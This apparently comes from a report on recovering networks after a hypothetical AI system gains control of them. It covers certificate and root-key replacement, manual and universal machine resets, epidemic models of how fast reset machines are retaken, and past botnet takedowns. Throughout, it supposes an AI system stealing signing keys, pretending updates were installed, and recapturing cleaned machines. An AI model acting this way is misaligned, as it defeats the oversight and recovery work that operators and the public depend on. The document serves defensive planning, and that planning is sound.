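In July 2024, DigiCert, a large commercial certificate authority, had only 24 hours to revoke certificates it had issued after faulty checks. For almost five years, some of its systems had left out an underscore that the rules require in one kind of address check. There was no sign that anyone had exploited the error, but the rules made no exception. DigiCert told 6,807 customers that it would revoke 83,267 certificates the next day. A federal court in Utah granted one customer, the health-benefits company Alegeus, a temporary restraining order that stopped DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. DigiCert then gave customers in exceptional circumstances, including operators of critical infrastructure, until 3 August.

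Let's Encrypt and DigiCert could each have issued the revocations within hours, but they could safely act only as fast as their customers could install replacements. Automation has made replacement faster since 2020, because an authority can now signal its customers' software to renew certificates early. An AI emergency would also give judges a stronger reason to refuse an order like the one Alegeus obtained. But in all three cases the customers had working networks for fetching their new certificates, and nobody was trying to steal the replacements.

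### Replacing the Secure Boot certificates

In 2026 Microsoft replaced the certificates behind Secure Boot, the part of a PC's firmware that checks the signature of each program that starts before Windows. The old certificates dated from 2011, and Microsoft had to get new ones into more than a billion devices, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) calls this one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts in the history of Windows PCs, with millions of different combinations of hardware and firmware to account for. The company delivered the certificates through its monthly updates and extended the rollout in stages as data came back from PCs that already had them. Some machines first needed new firmware from their manufacturer.

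According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026), the three old certificates expire on 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026. Microsoft had been working on replacing them since 2024, but a meaningful number of PCs still lacked the new certificates when the first date passed.

Some of the failures were hard to fix. *Microsoft admits it can't fix Windows 11 Secure Boot problems* (Windows Latest, 2026) describes a report from the manager of more than 7,000 HP laptops that forcing the new certificates onto a test machine made it require its disk-recovery key every time. Companies often keep those keys in the directory, so after an attack on the directory they might not be able to unlock such machines. A writer for the same site, working on no more than 15 PCs, gave up on one and replaced its motherboard. In July Microsoft blocked the update on some devices where it was failing, and *Watch out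 Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins, 2026) reported that certain older PCs whose makers no longer supply updates may never be able to install it.

PCs running unsupported versions of Windows don't get the new certificates. Windows 10 still had 36% of the Windows market in January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's Secure Boot replacements could be bad news for Windows 10 users* (2026), and those PCs get the certificates only if their owners have signed up for extended updates.

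A PC that missed the change still starts. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that such a PC also keeps installing ordinary updates, but can't receive new revocations, which tell the firmware to reject particular programs that run before Windows. The rule about lifetimes doesn't apply here, because the firmware still accepts software signed under the expired certificates. In 2023 attackers used old, flawed, but correctly signed startup programs to get the BlackLotus malware past Secure Boot. If researchers find another such program, Microsoft won't be able to block it on these PCs.

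The certificates behind Windows Update itself expire in 2027, with stricter consequences. *Windows Update Certificate Expiry in 2027* (Windows Forum, 2026) reports that supported PCs that get their updates directly from Microsoft may lose access to the service unless they have certain security updates by 17 May or 19 June, depending on the version. Pogorelec (2026) also reports this risk in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027*. If responders disconnected a region's PCs during those months to contain an AI system, the PCs might be unable to download the software meant to clean them once reconnected.

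### Replacing the DNS root key

DNSSEC adds signatures to answers from the domain name system (DNS), so that the servers that look up addresses can detect false answers. The chain of signatures ends at one key, the system's single root of trust. ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates internet names, changed this key on 11 October 2026, for only the second time since 2010.

ICANN created the new key in April 2024, published it on 11 January 2025 and started signing with it 21 months later. The long overlap gave operators time to adopt the key, which most of their servers do automatically. As Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains, the old key has to sign the new one, and a server must then observe the new key for at least 30 days before trusting it. An intruder would have to stay in control for at least that long to get servers to trust a false key.

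Even a planned key change can be delayed. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that ICANN postponed the first change of the DNS root zone's key-signing key from 2017 to 2018 because signals from some servers suggested that they weren't ready. ICANN also retired a key made in 2023 without using it, because the hardware that protected it had reached the end of its support. ICANN announced that by July 2026 more than 95% of the servers that report their status had the new key.

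The switch went ahead as planned. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice published on 16 October by the Japanese domain registry JPRS, relays ICANN's statement that the change was complete and that it was assessing reports of affected systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reports no large disruptions but mentions two individual complaints. One administrator said mail servers on older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed addresses, so emails were stuck. A router owner said his device's firmware contained only the old key.

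People can therefore replace a root of trust across the whole internet with very little harm, but it took two and a half years from the creation of the new key to its first use. The automatic method also depends on the old key being safe. An AI system that had stolen the old key could introduce its own new key the same way ICANN did.

### When a root of trust is lost

A recovery plan has to allow for the loss of any key, including the root key. Gruetzemacher recommends cryptographic authorisation partly because even a superintelligent system cannot overcome mathematical limits. He is probably right about those limits, but intruders rarely attack the mathematics. The Heartbleed bug exposed keys in a server's memory, and OpenAI's agents found keys in unprotected storage.

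Somebody with authority over the systems that trust a lost root has to replace it. A company can rebuild its own directory. Browser and operating-system makers decide which certificate authorities their products trust, and can remove one with an update. They removed the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011, after an intruder used it to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that was used against internet users in Iran. The Dutch government relied on DigiNotar for its own websites, so Microsoft delayed the removal in the Netherlands by a week to give the government time to switch. Replacing a key fixed in a chip at the factory may require replacing the chip.

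The browser makers could remove DigiNotar because their own update keys were safe. If an intruder also had those keys, nobody could prove over the network that a new key was genuine, and people would have to deliver it some other way. A manufacturer could publish the key's fingerprint, a short string computed from the key, in newspapers or have it read out on the radio, and a technician could check it against the key she received. The DNS root already depends on people meeting in person. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the gatherings, usually four a year, at which ICANN's staff use the root key in the presence of representatives from the internet community. An emergency replacement of the root key could start at such a meeting, though each operator might then have to install the new key by hand.

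People also need new credentials, and they have to prove who they are before they receive them. An email can't confirm a person's identity if the intruder controls the mail server, and an AI system can imitate a voice or a face on a video call. After a malware attack in December 2019, Justus Liebig University in Giessen, Germany, asked about 38,000 students and staff to collect new email passwords in person and show identification, ZDNet reported at the time. They queued at a university sports hall, in groups by date of birth, over about five days.

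At that rate, a country of 60 million people would need almost 1,600 such halls. Many countries check that many people on election days, using printed lists and thousands of polling stations, but nobody has tried this for digital credentials. The nearest national case is Estonia, which suspended the certificates of about 760,000 identity cards in November 2017 because of a flaw in their chips. Many holders updated their cards online, which was reasonable because nobody had found a stolen key. After a theft, the thief might be able to update cards online too.

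Inside a company, a few managers who know one another by sight could start the process. If each person with a new credential vouches for ten colleagues, three rounds cover a thousand employees. An impostor accepted in the first round could bring in more than a hundred others, so the company needs a paper record of who vouched for whom. Documents printed before the intrusion are better evidence of who works there than a staff database that the intruder may have edited.

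### The limits of revocation

A revoked credential fails the next time a system checks it, but revocation does not stop a program that is already running. If responders revoke the key that signed a malicious program, Windows may refuse to install it on another laptop, but any copy already in memory keeps running. A connection opened before the revocation may also stay open, because many systems check a certificate only at the start. Responders therefore have to end sessions and restart machines after revoking credentials. Even then, a machine with a copy of the model weights can run the model without a valid credential.

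Security companies are trying to shorten these steps. *Your company’s AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a conference demonstration in May 2026, in which the software company ServiceNow showed a "kill switch" for AI agents that businesses use. After a simulated alert, an executive pressed one button, which revoked an agent's permissions and traced its actions across every system it had touched. ServiceNow, which sells the product, staged the demonstration with an agent that its system already managed. An AI system using stolen employee accounts might not appear on that system's list of agents.

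Centralised revocation is also dangerous if an intruder gains control of it. An intruder who controls the directory can lock out every administrator, and one who holds a certificate authority's key can revoke its customers' certificates. The authoriser's key for licensed chips would give an intruder similar power over computing hardware. The owners would then have to prove their identity to their own systems. Many companies prepare for this with an emergency administrator account, whose password or hardware key they keep in a safe. They can also require two people to approve any mass revocation, which gives some protection against a stolen account but slows down legitimate administrators. Neither precaution helps if the intruder controls the directory server's operating system, because the intruder can then delete the emergency account or ignore the approval rule. A technician then has to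 go to the server and rebuild it.

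## Resetting machines one at a time by hand

In a manual reset, a person with physical access to a machine returns it to a known-good state. Done properly, it relies on nothing the intruder could have changed, so it is the most dependable way to recover a single machine. It is also slow. After a faulty software update in 2024, technicians at one firm needed three to five minutes to repair each PC, even though they only had to remove one file. A full reset takes perhaps half an hour of a technician's time, and much longer if she has to open the case.

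### The steps of a full reset

Suppose the technician is resetting one of the thousand office laptops.

| Step | What it does | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the laptop from every network | Stops the intruder from sending new commands | The intruder interferes with the reset or retakes the laptop halfway through |
| Start it from trusted media, such as a USB stick prepared on a clean machine | Keeps the installed operating system from running | The old system carries out the erasure and can leave parts of itself behind |
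| Erase the storage | Removes malicious programs, altered settings and any copy of the model weights | Hidden files survive next to the new system |
| Check or rewrite the firmware | Removes code that runs before the operating system | The firmware changes the new system as it loads |
| Reinstall the operating system with the latest fixes | Closes the flaws the intruder used | The intruder gets back in the same way |
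| Restore the employee's documents, but not the old programs | Brings back the work | The employee loses files, or a careless restore brings malicious software back |
| Issue new credentials | Makes stolen passwords and keys useless | The intruder logs in as the employee |
| Reconnect, once the company's servers are clean | Returns the laptop to use | A server that the intruder still commands reinstalls its software |

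If the technician suspects that the firmware has been altered, she should rewrite the chip that stores it before she switches the laptop on, because altered firmware could also tamper with the clean system on the USB stick.

Storage can also be hard to erase completely. A solid-state drive keeps spare memory that ordinary programs can't reach, so overwriting every file may miss some data. The drive has a built-in command for erasing everything, but its firmware carries out that command. If an intruder has altered the firmware, the drive can report success and erase nothing. For an important machine, a new drive is probably worth the money.

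Much of the half hour is spent waiting. A technician with ten laptops on a bench can start the next one while the first copies its files, so her time per laptop may fall to a few minutes. She can't overlap the work this way if the laptops are in ten different homes.

### Why a factory reset may not be enough

Many devices have a factory reset that restores their original software, usually from a copy in a reserved part of the device's storage. An intruder with administrator rights may have altered that copy. The reset normally does not change the firmware. It can also bring back an old version of the software, with its old flaws and factory-set password.

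Besides its main firmware, a PC has firmware in the drive, the network card and the graphics processor. Servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators operate the server even when it is switched off. A normal update may not clean compromised firmware, because the firmware already on the chip often handles its own updates and could discard the new version.

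*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (NIST SP 800-193; Regenscheid, 2018) gives equipment makers recommendations on protection, detection and recovery. For protection, a device should accept a firmware update only if it carries a valid signature. For detection, it should check its firmware for unauthorised changes before running it. For recovery, it should replace damaged firmware with a good copy kept out of the intruder's reach.

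A device can earn a label without doing all of this. According to AMI, a company that writes firmware, a "Protected" machine resists unauthorised changes but may be unable to repair itself if one gets through. A "Recoverable" machine can detect damage and repair it, and a "Resilient" machine meets all the guidelines. The difference between Protected and Recoverable matters most to the technician, because she may not have to open the case of a Recoverable laptop. AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* points out that the guidelines also apply to firmware in storage, network and graphics devices. She therefore needs to know whether the maker followed them for those parts or only for the main chip.

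A stolen signing key defeats these protections, as it does any signature check. The guidelines are also only recommendations, and many machines predate them.

#### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, a machine proves to another computer which firmware and software it started with. Many PCs have a security chip for this. As the laptop starts, each stage computes a hash of the next one, a short string that changes if any bit of the input changes, and sends it to the chip before running that stage. The chip holds a running value V and updates it each time:

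V(new) = H(V(old), H(next stage))

Here H is the hash function. Software can add to the running value but can't choose it, and only a restart resets it. The final value therefore depends on every stage and the order in which they ran. To check the laptop, the technician's computer sends it a random number. The chip signs this number together with V, using a key that never leaves the chip, and her computer compares V with the value a clean laptop would produce.

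This check will detect altered firmware if an earlier, genuine stage has already recorded the firmware's hash. The first stage has nothing before it to record its hash, so it has to be stored in hardware that the intruder can't rewrite. The technician also needs to know in advance which chip belongs to which laptop, because a compromised laptop could pass her question to a clean one and return the clean one's answer.

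Attestation could save a lot of work. If 900 of the thousand laptops gave the right values, she would have to open only 100 cases to deal with the firmware. But somebody has to know the right values for each combination of hardware and firmware, and Microsoft found millions of combinations when it replaced the Secure Boot certificates. A correct value also shows only what the machine started with, not that it is still clean, because an intruder may have broken in later through a flaw in genuine software.

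### Replacing the hardware: Barracuda in 2023

If nobody can confirm that a machine is clean, the owner can throw it away. In 2023 the security equipment maker Barracuda Networks recommended this for its Email Security Gateway, a box that scans a company's email for malicious software.

Intruders had been exploiting an unknown flaw in Barracuda's email gateways since October 2022. Barracuda identified the flaw on 19 May 2023 and sent out a fix the next day. *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) reports that within about two days the intruders had changed their malware to get around the clean-up. The investigators, from the security company Mandiant, linked the intruders to China. Between 22 and 24 May the intruders went after victims in at least 16 countries. On 6 June Barracuda told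 customers to replace affected gateways, whatever fixes they had installed.

Barracuda told Krebs on Security (2023) that about 5% of active gateways worldwide had shown signs of compromise by then. The security company Rapid7 counted roughly 11,000 vulnerable gateways on the internet, so around 550 would have been compromised. Barracuda supplied the replacements free of charge.

Austin Larsen of Mandiant, who worked on the investigation, said that Barracuda lacked full visibility into the compromised gateways and, out of caution, preferred replacing them to restoring them from their recovery partition, according to TechTarget's *Chinese nation state actor behind Barracuda ESG attacks*. Outsiders assumed that the malware had got into the firmware. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher in Berkeley, thought this likely, and Caitlin Condon of Rapid7 inferred that even wiping the device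 would not remove the intruders. Larsen's account suggests that replacing a few hundred boxes can be easier than proving that each one is safe. The case is only weak evidence that malware can make hardware impossible to clean.

In August the FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023) called the fixes ineffective and told customers to remove all the gateways immediately. However, SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Attack* reported that Mandiant had found no gateway newly compromised through the flaw since the fix of 20 May. These findings are compatible because the fix blocked new break-ins through the flaw but did not remove intruders who had already installed other means of access. After Barracuda had begun recommending replacement, the intruders added another hidden program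 to under 3% of the compromised gateways. Mandiant concluded that they had prepared for the clean-up in advance.

Owners still had work to do after replacing a gateway. The FBI told customers to revoke every password and certificate that had been on the old gateway and to search the rest of their network. An owner who copies the old gateway's settings onto the new one may also copy the intruders' access.

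This is probably the closest precedent for a reset against an AI system, because the intruders watched the clean-up and reacted to it within days. It was also very small. One manufacturer had data from all of its gateways and enough spares to send out, and couriers were working normally.

Intruders have tried to make malware survive factory resets on other equipment. Larsen lists a later Mandiant investigation of a group that designed malware to survive resets on devices used for remote access to company networks, though the investigation's title refers only to "persistence attempts".

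### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

The largest recent test of manual repair followed a faulty update, not an attack. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that run its software. The software expected 20 input fields but the file supplied 21, so the software read memory it should not have and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says that the company corrected the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the faulty file had by then affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total.

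The correction could not reach most of these machines over the network because they crashed again each time they started. Somebody had to start each one in safe mode, a restricted form of Windows, and delete the file. On many machines, this brought up a request for a 48-digit recovery key, because the disk was encrypted with BitLocker, a Windows feature that can require the key when a machine is started in an unusual way. Many administrators didn't have access to their keys, according to the University of Adelaide's *University mobilises CrowdStrike solution* (2024). The CyberWire noted that some of the keys may have been on machines that had also crashed.

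Staff at the accounting firm Grant Thornton Australia entered the keys faster by displaying them as barcodes on a screen and reading them into each PC with a shop scanner that cost AU$55. Employees brought in their PCs on the Monday after the failure, and the firm had repaired them all by lunchtime, at three to five minutes each, according to a report from The Register that Cybersecurity Reads (2024) reproduced. Servers took about 20 minutes each. The firm had over 100 of them, TechSpot reported, so one person would have needed more than 33 hours to repair them all.

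The missing keys caused so much trouble because this repair kept the contents of the disk. A full reset doesn't need the key because it erases the disk. On the day of the failure, the consultancy S-RM (2024) warned that businesses without their keys might have to rebuild large numbers of machines from scratch. An owner without the key therefore loses any data stored only on that disk, but can still reuse the machine. In an AI emergency, the AI system might also have the keys, since a server that can display every employee's recovery key is an obvious target.

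CrowdStrike says more than 97% of its Windows installations were online again by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages compare the number of installations online with the week before, so they include machines that never crashed. If half had crashed, for example, 3% still offline would mean that 6% of the crashed machines were not yet working. CrowdStrike also had an automated repair method from 22 July, so technicians did not do all of this by hand. According to AirlineGeeks' *Delta, CrowdStrike Spar Over July Meltdown*, Delta Air Lines' lawyer claims that an automated fix released on 21 July had its own bug and left many machines needing further work.

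FLYING's *IT Outage Cost Delta Air Lines $500 Million* reported that Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand and that its chief executive put the cost at half a billion dollars in five days. He was preparing to sue at the time, so the cost is one side's estimate. If each server took 20 minutes, as at Grant Thornton, the work would take about 13,300 hours, or more than three full working days for 500 technicians.

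Recovering most of 8.5 million machines in five days is encouraging, but this was an unusually easy case. There was no attacker, and the fix was known within hours and involved a single file. Nobody had to search for the affected machines because they had crashed, whereas an AI system would normally keep the machines it controls running. Administrators could also trust the instructions and tools they downloaded from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. With an AI system on the network, they would have to check whether the instructions were genuine.

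### Maersk's ten days

The Danish shipping company Maersk had to do something much closer to a full reset. On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware hit Maersk and many other firms. It spread through company networks and made computers unusable by scrambling their disks. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* puts the cost of the attack at $250 million or more.

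Snabe said that such a job would normally take six months. During the work, Maersk ran largely without computers, and its business volume fell by only 20%, according to CIO Dive. Employees who can keep ships moving without their usual systems give technicians time to do the work properly.

It isn't clear how much of the equipment was new. Snabe spoke of "new" servers and PCs, and SC Media's *NotPetya attack totally destroyed Maersk's computer network* reported on that basis that the company had replaced its machines. SecurityWeek reported that it had reinstalled the software on its existing machines. The second account seems more likely, because NotPetya damaged the data on disks and technicians could normally reuse the hardware. The difference would matter a lot in a larger emergency, when thousands of companies would be trying to buy PCs in the same week.

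Resetting the 49,000 machines by hand at 30 minutes each would take 24,500 hours of work. About 300 technicians could do that in ten eight-hour days, which is feasible for a large company that can hire help. But NotPetya followed a fixed program, so it could not detect which offices Maersk had cleaned or try a new route into them. Maersk also had the authority to reset every machine it owned, and the suppliers and contractors it relied on were mostly unaffected.

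### How long a billion machines would take

Microsoft estimated that the 8.5 million devices affected by the CrowdStrike outage were less than 1% of all Windows machines. That implies a total of more than 850 million, so a billion is a reasonable figure for the number of PCs to reset worldwide. At 30 minutes each, resetting them would take 500 million hours. A million technicians working eight-hour days would need about 62 working days, or about three months. By comparison, repairing all 8.5 million CrowdStrike machines at five minutes each would take about 700,000 hours.

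The general formula is:

working days = (machines × minutes per machine) ÷ (60 × technicians × hours worked per day)

| Case | Machines | Minutes each | Technicians | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 1 billion | 30 | 1 million | 62.5 |
| Quick work, or many machines at one bench | 1 billion | 5 | 1 million | 10.4 |
| Technicians open every case and rewrite the firmware | 1 billion | 120 | 1 million | 250 |
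| Fewer technicians | 1 billion | 30 | 100,000 | 625 |
| One country | 60 million | 30 | 100,000 | 37.5 |

A million technicians is conceivable, since the United States alone employs several hundred thousand computer support workers. But the same people would have to repair the servers that hospitals, banks and power companies depend on, and those should come first. If a technician also spends an hour travelling to each home and finds two PCs there, the time per machine doubles to an hour and the whole job takes 125 working days. Asking people to bring their machines to a school or an office, as Grant Thornton did, avoids most of this travel.

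Owners could also do the work themselves. An inexperienced owner might need three hours instead of 30 minutes, but a billion owners working at the same time could in principle finish in an afternoon. The total recovery time would then depend on how many owners fail or don't try. If 80% succeed and technicians spend an hour on each of the remaining 200 million machines, the technicians would need 25 working days.

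Past experience suggests a lower figure. Three weeks after the Heartbleed bug was disclosed, under 27% of the vulnerable certificates had been replaced, even though mostly professionals were responsible for them. If only 27% of owners reset their own PCs, and technicians spend 30 minutes on each of the rest, the technicians still need about 46 working days. Some owners will also reinstall Windows, leave the firmware untouched and believe they have finished. Every owner needs a trusted copy of the software on a USB stick or disc, which they can't safely make on the PC being reset.

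All these estimates assume that a machine stays clean after its reset, but an AI system that is still active could recapture it while technicians work on the others.

Replacing hardware takes longer still. Manufacturers ship roughly 250 million PCs a year. If 5% of a billion machines needed replacing, the 50 million new ones would take about ten weeks of global production and cost $25 billion at $500 each. Replacing all one billion would take four years and cost $500 billion, assuming factories were working normally. The 5% is only illustrative. It comes from the share of Barracuda gateways that showed signs of compromise, and nobody knows what share of PCs an AI system could damage badly enough to need replacing.

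### Machines with no easy manual reset

The procedure for a laptop assumes that a person can reach the machine, attach a keyboard and a USB stick, and switch it off for half an hour. Much of the world's digital infrastructure doesn't meet those conditions.

#### Cameras, routers and other embedded devices

A camera or a home router usually has no screen and can't start from a USB stick, so a technician may have to rely on its factory reset button. In announcing SP 800-193, NIST noted that device firmware is often permanently installed and that some owners rarely or never update it. An intruder can't alter permanent firmware, but the maker can't fix its flaws either. If the maker has gone out of business or stopped issuing updates, the owner's realistic choices are to replace the device or keep it off the internet.

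On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers broke into the network that managed the European satellite service of Viasat, an American company, and overwrote part of the memory in tens of thousands of customers' modems. Viasat said that a factory reset could restore the modems, but it shipped almost 30,000 replacements to get customers online faster. Mailing a replacement for a cheap home device may be quicker than explaining how to repair the old one.

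#### Industrial controllers

Factories, waterworks and power stations use small, sturdy computers to operate pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Each runs a program that engineers wrote for that particular plant, so the manufacturer's standard software can't replace it. An engineer has to stop the equipment, load the program, restore settings such as pressure limits, and test the result before people can safely rely on it. If the only copy of the program was on an office computer that the AI system controlled, the engineer has to check it line by line against printed plans or rewrite it.

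Operators can sometimes keep the plant running by hand in the meantime. In December 2015 attackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine and destroyed the firmware of devices that connected substations to their control centres. Crews drove to the substations, switched the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. The damaged devices had to be replaced, which took far longer. Manual operation requires breakers with manual controls and enough people who know how to use them.

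#### Satellites

Technicians can almost never reach a satellite, so its operator has to reset it by radio. Some satellites have a simple circuit that can restart the main computer even when its software no longer responds, and a basic copy of that software in read-only memory. The operator can then reload the rest from the ground. This works only if the satellite still accepts the operator's commands. An intruder who has replaced the keys the satellite uses to check commands may lock the operator out, and a new satellite can take years to build and launch. Staff can reset the ground stations by hand, and should do so before sending any new software to the satellite.

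#### Cloud machines

A company that rents computers from a cloud provider normally gets virtual machines, which are programs that behave like separate computers and share the provider's hardware. The customer can't visit them but often doesn't need to, because a technician can delete a virtual machine and create a new one from a clean copy in minutes, and can do this for hundreds at once. Repairing an existing one is more awkward. After the CrowdStrike failure, administrators couldn't start a rented server in safe mode in person, so they often had to detach its virtual disk, connect the disk to a working machine, delete the faulty file and move the disk back.

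Creating a new virtual machine cleans only the layers that the customer controls. The physical server, its firmware and the program that divides the server into virtual machines belong to the provider. If the AI system has reached any of those, the new machine starts under the AI system's control, and the provider's staff have to reset the physical server before the customer's recovery work is of any use.

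## Resetting whole populations of machines at once

The estimate that a million technicians could reset a billion PCs in about three months assumes that each PC stays clean afterwards. If the AI system is still active, it can retake the first PCs while the technicians work on the rest. A universal reset avoids this by returning every machine in a large population to a known-good state at about the same time. Nobody has tried this on machines that an AI system was trying to keep control of. The closest precedents are remote clean-ups of botnets, which police forces and companies have carried out for years, with mixed results.

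### Why speed matters

Researchers have long modelled malware as an epidemic, as Takashita notes. In one of the simplest models, the intruder can retake a machine as soon as somebody has reset it:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − gI

I is the number of compromised machines, N is the total number, and t is time in days. The recapture rate b is the number of machines that each compromised machine takes over per day when almost all others are clean. The term in brackets is the share of machines that are still clean, so the spread slows as the AI system runs out of targets. The reset rate g is the share of compromised machines that people reset each day.

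The number of compromised machines stops changing when I/N = 1 − g/b, which is 80% if b is 1 and g is 0.2. In a population of 10 million, people would reset 1.6 million machines every day, the AI system would retake the same number, and 8 million would stay compromised indefinitely. A million technicians working through a billion PCs could reset 16 million a day, or 1.6% of the total, so about 98% of the PCs would stay compromised.

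People win only if g is larger than b. They can raise g by resetting machines faster, or lower b by isolating or patching machines. Isolation removes connections that the AI system uses to spread. If it removes 90% of them, b falls to 0.1, and the compromised share drops from 80% to 1% in about 38 days. Patching leaves the AI system fewer targets by fixing the flaws it exploits. If a share p of all machines is patched, the long-run compromised share is 1 − p − g/b, or zero if that is negative.

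| Measure, with g = 0.2 a day | b | Share patched | Share compromised in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets only | 1 | 0% | 80% |
| Cut half the connections | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Patch half the machines | 1 | 50% | 30% |
| Do both | 0.5 | 50% | 10% |
| Cut 90% of the connections | 0.1 | 0% | 0% |

Nobody knows what b would be for a capable AI system. In a small network full of planted flaws, the worm that Guan and colleagues built spread to about 20 of 33 machines in a week, so b was roughly 0.6 a day if the worm started from one machine. Conventional worms can spread far faster. In January 2003, the Slammer worm at first doubled its numbers every 8.5 seconds.

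The model also leaves out two things that would help an AI system. The system could find a new flaw, which would make patched machines vulnerable again. It could also attack from a few servers of its own, which could let it retake machines even after people had reset all of them.

### What a few survivors can do

A universal reset makes g very large for a short time. If 10 million machines all reset within an hour, a recapture rate of 1 a day hardly matters during that hour. The outcome depends on how many machines the reset missed, and even a miss rate of 0.01% leaves 1,000 machines compromised.

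If people then stop resetting machines and b stays at 1, the AI system retakes half the population after (1/b) × ln(N/I₀ − 1) days, where I₀ is the number of survivors. For 1,000 survivors this is ln(9,999), or about nine days.

| Machines missed, out of 10 million | b | Days until half are compromised again |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (1%) | 1 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 (0.01%) | 1 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 16.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 18.4 |
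| 1,000 | 0.1 | 92.1 |

Improving the reset a thousandfold, so that it misses one machine instead of 1,000, gains only a week, while halving the recapture rate gains nine days and is probably much easier. The main benefit of a universal reset is therefore the time it gives people to patch machines and close connections while the AI system holds very few machines. Continuing to reset machines also helps. If the reset rate g stays at 0.2 and the recapture rate b falls to 0.1, the 1,000 machines that the first reset missed fall to one in about ten weeks.

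### Channels that could carry a universal reset

#### Operating-system updates

Microsoft, Apple and Google can each send software to very many devices. Microsoft used its monthly updates to deliver new Secure Boot certificates to PCs around the world, but this took many months. A small file can go out much faster. CrowdStrike's faulty update, for example, reached millions of Windows machines in just over an hour.

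A complete operating system is much larger. Sending a 5-gigabyte system to a billion PCs in one day would require about 460 terabits per second. That is around 15 times the traffic reported in the US Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* for some of the largest attacks by four botnets, which investigators disrupted in March 2026. Microsoft could instead deliver an encrypted package over several weeks and send only the short decryption key at the chosen hour. But every PC would have to store the package until then, and an AI system that controls the PC could delete it.

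The main weakness of updates is that the operating system installs them. If an AI system controls the operating system, it can refuse an update and report that it was installed. Updates are therefore much better at protecting clean machines, which lowers b, than at recovering compromised ones.

#### Device management

A company can use its device-management server to order every enrolled laptop to wipe itself and reinstall its software. The order contains very little data, and a thousand laptops could finish over a weekend. As with updates, an intruder in a laptop's operating system can make it ignore the order, so staff would have to check which laptops had complied and reset the others by hand. This method wouldn't reach most home PCs, because they aren't enrolled with a device-management server.

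#### Internet providers

Many internet providers can change the settings and software of the routers they supply to customers. They can't clean a laptop behind the router, but they can stop it from spreading anything by limiting the customer's connection to a few sites that offer clean software. They also know which customer is using which IP address, so American investigators routinely depend on them when they need to tell people their devices were infected.

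Providers and backbone companies can also null-route a command server's address, which means discarding all traffic sent to it. Infected devices then can't reach the server at that address, and nobody has to touch the devices.

#### Hardware that lets the owner force a reset

The channels above all have trouble with a device whose software is entirely under an intruder's control. Xu, Huber and colleagues (2019) designed a system called Cider for this case, in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*. It is meant for owners with large numbers of small connected devices, and works as follows:

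1. When a device starts, a small recovery program runs first, from storage that other software can't alter.
2. The program checks whether the owner's server has approved the installed firmware. If it hasn't, the program downloads and installs an approved version.
3. The program starts a hardware timer that will restart the device when it runs out. Then it hands over to the normal firmware.
4. To postpone the restart, the device has to obtain a signed ticket from the owner's server.
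5. To force a reset, the server stops issuing tickets. The timer runs out and the device returns to the first step.

An intruder can't stop the reset by blocking the tickets, because the timer runs out sooner without them. Petrie's off-switches for AI chips rely on the same principle, but his chips stop working, whereas a Cider device restarts with clean software. If each ticket postponed the restart by an hour, the whole population would restart within about an hour after the owner stopped issuing them.

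Xu and colleagues built Cider on three commercially available boards, ranging from fairly powerful to very simple, and found that it generally had a negligible effect on performance. An intruder who controls the network could still keep devices from reaching the server. The devices would then restart over and over without doing anything useful, although the intruder couldn't use them either. The larger limitation is that the owner has to set Cider up before the intrusion. It could make future cameras and routers much easier to recover, but not the billions that people already own.

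### What happened when police cleaned up botnets

Kepner, Bernays and colleagues describe a botnet takedown as a process that normally takes months to years. Investigators identify the victims and the infected machines, work out how the malware spreads and communicates, patch the machines, and seize the domain names that the operators use to send commands. With b at 1 a day, an AI system could retake half of 10 million machines many times over in that period.

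#### Using the malware's own commands

In May 2018 the FBI seized a domain used by VPNFilter, malware on at least 500,000 routers and storage devices, and asked owners to restart their routers. A restart cleared the most dangerous parts of the malware, but a small first part survived and tried to download the rest from the seized domain, which showed investigators where the infected routers were. Removing the first part required a factory reset, and more than two years later thousands of devices were still contacting the domain. Trend Micro attributes VPNFilter to Sandworm, a Russian group that later built another router botnet, Cyclops Blink, which the FBI disrupted in 2022.

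The Emotet clean-up of 2021 came closer to a universal reset. The US Department of Justice reported that about 1.6 million computers appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021. Police in several countries took over Emotet's servers and replaced the malware there with their own file, which infected computers then downloaded as a routine Emotet update. The file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators. On 25 April 2021 it uninstalled Emotet from all of them, according to *Emotet malware forcibly removed today by German police update* (Dissent, 2021).

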